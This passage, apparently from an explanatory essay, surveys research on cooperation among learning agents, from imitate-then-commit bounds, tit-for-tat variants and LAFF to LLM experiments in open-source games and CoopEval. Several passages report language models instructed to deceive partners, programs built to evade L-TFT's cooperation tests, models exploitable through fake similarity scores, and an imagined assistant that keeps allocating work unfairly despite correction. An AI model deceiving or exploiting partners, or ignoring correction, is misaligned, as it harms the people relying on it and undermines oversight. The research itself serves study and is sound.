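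The general argument follows the same lines. Compatibility means that the copied rounds probably gave the partner nearly its benchmark payoff or more. Once the algorithm commits, the partner can do at least as well on average by choosing its best reply, and consistency means that it will come close to doing so. The algorithm never has to learn the partner's payoffs. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues bound the average altruistic regret per round by

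δ(K) + ε₁ + δ₁ + ((T − m)/T) · (ε₀ + δ₀).

Here ε₁ and δ₁ are the margin and failure probability for compatibility over the first m rounds, and ε₀ and δ₀ are those for consistency over the whole match. The cost of imperfect copying is

δ(K) = min{1, N^(2(m+1)) · m · ln K / K}.

The bound seems to omit a small term. Two robots that alternate left and right in step earn 1 a round, while always choosing the same side would have earned either of them 1/2. A partner that builds up such a surplus during the copied rounds could then respond badly for a while and still count as consistent. Adding m/T to the bound allows for this, because the surplus can't exceed 1 point per copied round.

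### How many matches to watch

The next table shows how many records make δ(K) at most 0.05 in a two-action game if the unspecified constant in the underlying theorem is 1.

| Rounds copied | Records that suffice |
|---|---|
| 3 | 186,000 |
| 5 | 6.4 million |
| 10 | 20 billion |
| 20 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000 (the whole match) | A number with more than 600 digits |

The last row is pure imitation, in which the algorithm copies a member throughout. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain why imitation is difficult in long matches. A single mistake can lead to a situation missing from the records, where the imitator has nothing to copy. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake in each round and gets nothing from the first mistake onwards. It then loses about half a round of a ten-round match on average, but 37 rounds of a 100-round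 match. They prove that, in the worst case, the total loss grows with the number of possible situations and the square of the match length, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do. In a repeated game every history is a separate situation, so the number of situations itself grows exponentially with the match length.

Committing early avoids most of this loss, but the requirements in the table are still impractical beyond a few rounds. A short copying period may also conflict with the assumption of compatibility. If a handshake takes two rounds in which both players earn nothing, members can't average within 0.1 of the benchmark until round 20.

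These figures cover every possible history, but a real population may produce very few. If there are four types, each with its own two-round code, and members always play the same equilibrium after a given pair of codes, there are only 16 possible openings. If these are equally common, 100 records leave about a 0.2 per cent chance that the next opening is new. Suppose also that T is 1,000, m is 20 and members keep their average regret below 0.07 in 99 per cent of matches, which is about what multiplicative weights can guarantee. The bound on altruistic regret, including the extra m/T, is then about 0.2 per round. Half of that comes from the two handshake rounds, which lower the average of the copied period.

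A designer should therefore measure how varied the population's play is before deciding whether the method is practical. One simple way is to set aside some records and count how many have opening rounds that don't appear in the remaining records.

Robots can sometimes learn a partner's limits from a few observations. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a learner watched a robot with hidden constraints work alongside a demonstrator. In a task with two mobile robot arms, the learner's error in inferring these constraints fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Watching both robots worked better than watching only the constrained one, because the demonstrator's reactions also gave evidence about the constraints. The learner had to identify only a limited set of constraints, whereas a convention can depend on the whole history of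 the interaction.

When the players share payoffs, records can also guide self-play training towards an existing convention. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes an earlier method by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich that combines self-play with examples of the population's behaviour. With these examples, training reaches the right convention from a wider range of starting points. In the corridor game, records of robots swerving left would make training more likely to settle on left.

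### Which newcomers the records cover

The theorem covers partners drawn from the same population as the records, with the same frequencies. It covers a program that nobody has written yet if that program follows the existing convention and does not change the population's overall pattern of play.

The bound for familiar partners, b, does not cover a newcomer with a different convention, even one that is socially intelligent among its own kind. If the newcomer uses the opposite code for its type, the algorithm will confidently choose the wrong action and give it 2 points a round, whereas guessing would give it 3 on average. If a share λ of partners are newcomers of this sort, the overall bound is (1 − λ) · b + λ. With b = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, it rises to 0.28.

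The designer can collect new records once the newcomers have played one another. But adding these to the old records isn't enough to restore the guarantee, because members of the two groups may not be compatible with each other. The algorithm would first need to identify which group its partner came from.

Experiments with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players rely on conventions to interpret each other's hints, suggest that the source of the records can matter. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents trained on human games did better with a diverse group of unfamiliar players than human experts did, although each expert had played for more than 500 hours. According to the paper, the training data may have helped because it came from a single website with few experts, so it resembled the diverse group's play more than expert play.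 The experts also tended to play with people they knew.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) test how well a method learns existing human conventions from a small sample of games. They released only 3,079 human games and kept the test partners, agents trained to play like people, on a controlled server. Because these partners imitate human play, the test provides little evidence about how a method would do with partners that have conventions of their own.

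No published experiment seems to have tried imitate-then-commit. In *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) apply the theory to language-model assistants, but without experiments. They imagine an assistant that keeps allocating work unfairly despite repeated correction, until the staff stop telling it about their constraints. Conversations between people may contain no examples of this reaction, so a model trained to imitate those conversations may not learn to ask follow-up questions. Çelikok and colleagues conclude that direct imitation may be the wrong training objective. The theorem's assumptions may also fail in this case, because staff who give up on an assistant too early may not have low regret.

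Imitate-then-commit also cannot look for a better outcome than the one it copied. *ConventionPlay*, which Loftin co-wrote, addresses this in tasks where both players share the same reward. The agent's training partners include some that know only one convention and others that can adapt to several, though not all. The agent has to find out what its partner can do, then either follow the partner's convention or steer it to a better one. The paper reports better results than existing methods with partners that could follow several conventions. The method assumes that a new partner is equally likely to follow any known convention, so a rare one gets as much weight in training as a common one. This helps if some conventions become more or less common in the population, but the agent still learns only conventions that appeared in its training population.

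## Giving later designers a reason to cooperate

Records of a population's matches help only with partners that follow that population's conventions. A designer can also try to influence how later partners are designed. If exploiting an algorithm earns less than cooperating with it, a self-interested later designer has no reason to write a program that exploits it. This approach doesn't require predicting later programs, but it assumes that their designers want high payoffs and can find out how the algorithm reacts.

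### Learning equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz treated the choice of algorithm as a game between designers. Two learning algorithms A and B are in learning equilibrium if

V(X, B) ≤ V(A, B) and V(X, A) ≤ V(B, A) for every learning algorithm X.

X can be any algorithm, including those that nobody has written. A proof can cover them all by showing a limit on what any sequence of moves can earn, whatever program produces it. Tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. A partner earns 5 only by defecting while tit-for-tat cooperates. Tit-for-tat then defects until the partner cooperates again, and the partner gets 0 in that round. The partner therefore gets a 0 between any two 5s, and a 5 and a 0 average only 2.5. Every other round gives the partner 3 or 1, so no partner can average more than 3 in the long run. Tit-for-tat earns 3 with its own copy, so two tit-for-tat players are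 in learning equilibrium.

If the match has a known last round, a partner can gain 2 points by defecting in that round, which averages 0.02 points a round over 100 rounds.

The condition considers only one designer switching at a time, so two algorithms that always defect are also in learning equilibrium. Both designers would do better if they switched to tit-for-tat together, but neither gains by switching alone. A group can also have aims that the payoffs don't capture. Southampton's team wanted one of its programs to win and accepted very low scores for the helpers, so the threat of a low score would not have deterred it.

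The condition also assumes that the partner already uses its equilibrium algorithm. In the corridor game, two left-swerving robots are in learning equilibrium, and so are two right-swerving ones, but a mixed pair still collides. If a designer mistakenly deploys a program that always defects, tit-for-tat makes that program earn less than it could have, but tit-for-tat also earns only about 1 a round.

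In large games, it may be too hard to compute an algorithm with such properties. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) studies non-manipulable learning, where, roughly, a strategic partner can't profit by steering the learner. It proves that a fast algorithm with this property in games of every size would give a fast way to approximate Nash equilibria in two-player games. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. This difficulty doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the proof for tit-for-tat takes a few lines.

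### Learning tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat can easily detect whether its partner has cooperated in a small game. In larger games, both players may still be learning how to cooperate, so a harmful move could be selfish or a mistake. Clifton and Riché designed learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT) for this problem.

The designers first have to agree on a welfare function, a rule that gives each pair of payoffs a single score. The experiments used the sum of the two players' rewards. L-TFT then maintains four estimates as it plays:

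- a cooperative policy, which it trains to maximise the welfare function;
- a punishment policy, which it trains to minimise the partner's reward;
- a model of the partner as a fellow cooperator, which assumes that the partner learns by the same method, maximises the same sum and sometimes explores at random;
- a flexible model, which it fits to the partner's moves without assuming anything about the partner's aims.

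After each episode of 20 rounds, L-TFT checks how well the two models predict the partner's recent moves. Each model's score is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to those moves, so a score closer to zero is better. Suppose the cooperative model predicts a 95 per cent chance of cooperation in each round, but the partner cooperated in only 12 of 20 rounds. The flexible model, which has learned a rate of 60 per cent, scores −0.67, and the cooperative model scores −1.23. If the partner had cooperated in 19 rounds, both models would have scored −0.20, and the scores would have provided no evidence that the partner was departing from the cooperative model.

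Because chance affects these scores, L-TFT resamples them many times and recalculates the difference each time. At the most tolerant setting, it punishes only if about 95 per cent of the resampled differences count against the partner. It also averages the result with those of recent episodes. L-TFT announces each punishment so that another copy of L-TFT doesn't punish in return or treat the harsh moves as evidence of selfishness, which helps prevent endless retaliation.

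Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT ten times each in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a version of the Coin Game where a player loses 2 points when the other takes its coin. At the tolerant setting, L-TFT reached the cooperative outcome in both games when paired with another L-TFT learner or with the exploiter that simulates its test. With a naive learner, L-TFT kept punishing, which also lowered its own payoff. Clifton and Riché regard this loss as a normal drawback of a deterrent.

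These results are encouraging, but they fall short of a learning equilibrium, which would require a limit on what every possible partner can earn. The test for cooperation could also misjudge a later program that cooperates but learns by a different method, because its early mistakes might not look like those the test assumes. L-TFT also requires access to its partner's rewards, and Clifton and Riché point out that this gives people a reason to misreport them.

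### Adapting without rewarding bullies

A learner that finds the best reply to every partner can be easy to exploit. *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) illustrates this with a version of Chicken.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Dare | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

If the partner always dares, the learner's best reply is to yield and take 0.25. A designer who knows the learner will do this can deploy a program that always dares and earn 1 a round.

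DiGiovanni and Tewari designed the algorithm LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly) to adapt to many partners without inviting this. They call an outcome fair if it maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their maximin values. In this game, the players can reach a fair outcome by tossing a public coin each round to decide who dares, which gives each player 0.625 on average.

The learner must also be able to enforce the fair outcome. Suppose the partner earns u a round in the fair outcome and s a round under punishment, can gain at most r by breaking the agreement once, and faces up to K rounds of punishment. DiGiovanni and Tewari require

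K·u ≥ K·s + r + ε,

where ε is a small safety margin. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, u is 3, s is 1 and r is 2. One round of punishment exactly cancels the gain from a defection, and two rounds make defecting clearly unprofitable.

LAFF has guarantees for three classes of partner:

- Bounded-memory partners follow a fixed rule that depends on the last K rounds and gives every action some chance.
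- Followers learn a best reply once the other player's behaviour settles down. Some accept any bargain that LAFF can enforce, and others accept only the fair one.
- Adversarial partners may do anything, and LAFF aims only for its maximin value against them.

LAFF tries the most profitable strategies first. It begins by learning a best reply, and stays with it if the partner is generous enough. Otherwise it tries to bully the partner, then to enforce the fair outcome, and finally falls back on its maximin strategy. It moves on only when its average payoff falls clearly below its current target. Before each of the last two steps, it tries the best reply again with a lower target.

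LAFF also checks for exploitation. If its best reply earns less than its fair share, it stops adapting and enforces the fair outcome. In Chicken, it then keeps following the public coin even if the partner always dares. The partner earns 1 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, averaging 0.5 instead of the 0.625 it could have earned by cooperating. But LAFF averages only 0.125, half of what it would have earned by yielding every time.

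This sacrifice is worthwhile only if it changes what designers deploy. Suppose LAFF's threat leads a share s of the designers who would otherwise use a bully to choose fair play instead. LAFF then averages 0.625s + 0.125(1 − s) with their programs, compared with 0.25 if it always yielded to bullies, so the threat is worthwhile if s is above 1/4. The threat has no effect on old bullies that nobody can change.

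With high probability, LAFF's total regret over T rounds grows no faster than

(S·A·log(T/δ))^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

apart from a constant factor. S is the number of situations that the players can distinguish, A is the number of actions, and δ is a small failure probability. Average regret thus shrinks roughly like 1 over the cube root of T, and halving it takes about eight times as many rounds. With two actions, two rounds of memory and a public signal for each player, S is 1,024. If the constant were 1 and δ were 0.01, the bound would still allow a regret of about 0.56 a round after 200,000 rounds, when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Like some of the earlier bounds, it promises little in matches of realistic length.

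The guarantee leaves out partners that would profit from LAFF's willingness to adapt. For these, DiGiovanni and Tewari prove instead that a bounded-memory bully can't average more than its fair share in the long run, provided that LAFF can enforce the fair outcome. The proof covers only this kind of exploitation, not programs that change their behaviour to evade LAFF's tests, like the exploiter written for L-TFT.

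DiGiovanni and Tewari also played LAFF against seven other algorithms in 11 games, with 50 matches of 200,000 rounds per pairing in each game. LAFF's regret stopped growing in most games, but in three it kept growing steadily against partners that the theorem is supposed to cover. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that the tests for switching strategies were hard to tune, or that the matches were too short. Within the pool, two copies of LAFF were in equilibrium, earning 0.77 and 0.74 in the two roles. A player who switched to M-Qubed, the best alternative, would have earned 0.76 in the first role or 0.72 in the second. With margins this small, a slightly better new algorithm could upset the equilibrium.

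### Can another learning rule invade?

The designers in these arguments choose their algorithms deliberately. In the evolutionary version, successful learning rules simply spread. Suppose a population uses rule A and a small share ε switches to rule B. B spreads if

(1 − ε)·V(B, A) + ε·V(B, B) > (1 − ε)·V(A, A) + ε·V(A, B).

When ε is very small, the result depends mainly on whether V(B, A) is greater than V(A, A). If two copies of A are in learning equilibrium, no B does better against A than A itself does. But a rule that does equally well can still spread by chance and leave the population open to defectors, as "always cooperate" can among tit-for-tat players.

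DiGiovanni and Tewari's results let us check this for selfish learning, where an algorithm adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own reward. Q-learning is the standard example. The next table shows what a rare newcomer earns, on average over the 11 games, in a population that uses a single algorithm. Each figure is the lower of the newcomer's averages in the two roles, which is how DiGiovanni and Tewari measured success. Where the newcomer uses the same algorithm as the population, the figure is what existing members earn.

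| Population | Q-learning earns | Bully earns | LAFF earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Q-learning | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| All Bully | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| All LAFF | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Both Bully and LAFF can invade a population of Q-learners. Bullies do badly once they meet one another, so Q-learning can invade them in turn. A population of only Bully and Q-learning would settle at about 37 per cent Bully and 63 per cent Q-learning, with an average payoff of 0.70. LAFF would earn 0.71 in that mixture, just enough to invade. None of the other seven algorithms could invade a population of LAFF. In 1,000 simulations of replicator dynamics with all eight algorithms, LAFF took over the whole population on average.

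Selfish learning is unstable here because it gives in to any partner that insists on more. Like any tournament result, however, this one depends on the pool. LAFF's designers chose the other seven algorithms, and none of them was written to exploit LAFF.

### When designers disagree about what is fair

L-TFT and LAFF both punish partners that depart from a cooperative outcome, so a later designer must aim for the same outcome to avoid punishment. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is a serious weakness when a game has several reasonable cooperative outcomes. Clifton and Riché, who designed L-TFT, co-wrote the paper.

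The problem is easy to see in a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Someone who wants to maximise the total payoff would always choose Bach, for a total of 5, while someone who wants equal payoffs would always choose Stravinsky. Someone who wants to maximise the product of the payoffs would alternate, because averages of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, while either concert alone gives 4. All three rules lead to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so experiments with that game can't show how they differ. The same is true of the Coin Game, the only other game in which Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT.

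In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues trained agents for the repeated version of this game and paired agents from separate training runs. With LOLA, agents from the same run averaged 2.69 and 1.34, but agents from different runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70, about what each player could guarantee without any cooperation (1.33 and 0.67).

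The second method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, trains a cooperative policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and punishes departures from that policy. The researchers trained some agents to maximise the total payoff and others to avoid inequality. The table gives averages over 40 training runs.

| Welfare functions | Training | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the total | Same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
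| Both use the total | Separate runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both avoid inequality | Same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both avoid inequality | Separate runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One uses each | Separate runs | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Separate training did almost no harm when the agents used the same welfare function. When they used different ones, they earned nothing, less than two players who never tried to cooperate would have earned. A designer who tested each agent only with others that used the same welfare function would have found nearly perfect cooperation.

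One remedy is for designers to agree on a welfare function in advance. A widely used algorithm might help by giving later designers a standard to follow. But Stastny and colleagues expect full agreement to become impractical as systems grow more complex.

Their other remedy is norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. In the 2021 paper, Stastny and colleagues report that these policies cooperated significantly more often in experiments, but that some failures remain because of a trade-off between cooperating with more partners and resisting exploitation.

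The working draft illustrates this trade-off with a simple protocol. Before play, each agent announces which welfare functions it accepts. If the lists overlap, the agents choose at random from the functions they share. Otherwise, they use a default policy. The draft gives payoffs of 1.0 and 0.3 when the lists don't overlap. The other payoffs below follow from the concert game.

| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 insists on equality |
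|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts both | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 insists on the total | 4, 1 | 1, 0.3 |

If both agents are flexible, player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting on the total, and player 2 can raise its own from 1.5 to 2 by insisting on equality, but both do worse if both insist. Player 1 does better by being flexible only if it expects player 2 to insist more than half the time. The choice of fairness rule is therefore another game of Chicken, and if one algorithm accepts any reasonable rule, other designers gain by making theirs accept only their favourite. LAFF instead uses one fixed standard, which DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge may prevent it from cooperating with partners that have a different idea of fairness.

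### Programs that read each other's code

The remaining approaches change the conditions under which the algorithms meet. In an open-source game, each designer submits a program that can read the partner's program before choosing its moves. This makes cooperation possible even in a single round. Suppose a program cooperates if the partner's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both designers submit this program, each earns 3. A designer who switches to any other program can earn at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

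This simple program is useless with later algorithms, because it would defect against a cooperative program that differed by one character. A more flexible program has to predict what unfamiliar code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this. They showed the models the code of 239 strategies from the Axelrod library and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time with comments and descriptive class names removed, and 84 per cent with every name replaced by a meaningless string. The models were less accurate on strategies that make random moves.

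This is impressive, but it isn't enough to decide whom to trust, because the test gives the same label to always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which respond very differently to a defection.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the language model Kimi-K2 write programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. They gave it one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deception or exploitation, or use deception when it helps. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Before every stage after the first, the model could read its partner's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

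The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their partners, and the cooperative agents were exploited only moderately. But readable code didn't ensure that cooperation would spread. Under replicator dynamics, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture.

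As the match went on, the programs also relied less on their partner's code and more on their partner's past moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner warn that real partners may not reveal everything, and that the models may have learned about famous strategies from their training data. An agent that runs on a neural network is much harder to read than a short program, so its owner couldn't prove its intentions just by publishing it.

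### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, helped fund the study. The players were language models told to maximise their own points in one of four social dilemmas. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

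- Repetition lets the same players meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one.
- Reputation gives a player a new partner each round and shows it that partner's recent history. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation lets players hand their decision to a mediator with a published rule, such as "cooperate if everyone delegates, and otherwise defect".
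- Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay its partner 2 points, it keeps only 1, and the cooperator gets 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the partner does.

With mediation and contracts, each model proposed a rule, the players voted, and they then decided whether to use the winner.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium. More precisely, if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, the players can reach it in an equilibrium of the modified game. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round, and the proof for reputation uses the fuller histories. The proof covers any rational players, including models that don't exist yet. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict which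 outcome the players will reach.

The researchers tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They ran each combination of players, game and mechanism three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after replicator dynamics, which the researchers couldn't apply to reputation.

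| Mechanism | Equal mixture of models | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller histories | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The order of repetition and mediation, in the middle of the ranking, is uncertain because their ranges overlap. The paper gives margins of 0.14 for repetition and 0.08 for mediation. The gap between contracts and reputation is much larger.

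Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts state the new incentives explicitly, while a player who sees only a partner's history has to work out what that history implies. Tewolde also stresses that the study compared particular versions of each mechanism, and that other versions might rank differently.

### Would the results hold for new models?

The four mechanisms have similar theoretical guarantees, but their measured results ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. A designer could not have predicted this range from the theorem alone. The measurements also come from six models that newer ones have begun to replace.

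Without any mechanism, GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, while the newer models almost always defected. A tester who had used only GPT-4o would have expected too much cooperation from the newer models. But with the mechanisms, the newer models generally earned more than GPT-4o, and cooperation rose as more successful models replaced weaker ones. This suggests that better reasoning helps when cooperation is in a player's interest.

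Contracts have the best chance of carrying over. Once players have accepted a contract that makes cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does, a new model needs only to understand its own payoffs, without predicting its partner or sharing the partner's idea of fairness. The contracts proposed by the models achieved this in 81 per cent of cases in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94 per cent in a three-player game about contributing to a shared good, at least in the weak sense that cooperating never gave a player a lower payoff than defecting. But someone has to enforce the payments, and the players still have to agree on a contract, which could revive the dispute about fairness.

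The results for reputation are less likely to carry over, because the models didn't respond to incentives as the theory predicts. When Tewolde and colleagues lowered the chance of another round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation under reputation tended to rise, even though players had less to gain from a good reputation. A model that calculated its interests more accurately might behave differently.

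Tewolde also describes a later experiment in which language models were told how similar their partner was to them. The models generally cooperated more when the reported similarity was higher, but whether the score was meaningful or arbitrary made little difference. A later designer could exploit such models by getting a high similarity score for a program that defects. Tewolde and colleagues have not yet established whether the four main mechanisms withstand agents built to exploit them, or whether stronger agents would use the mechanisms to take advantage of weaker ones.
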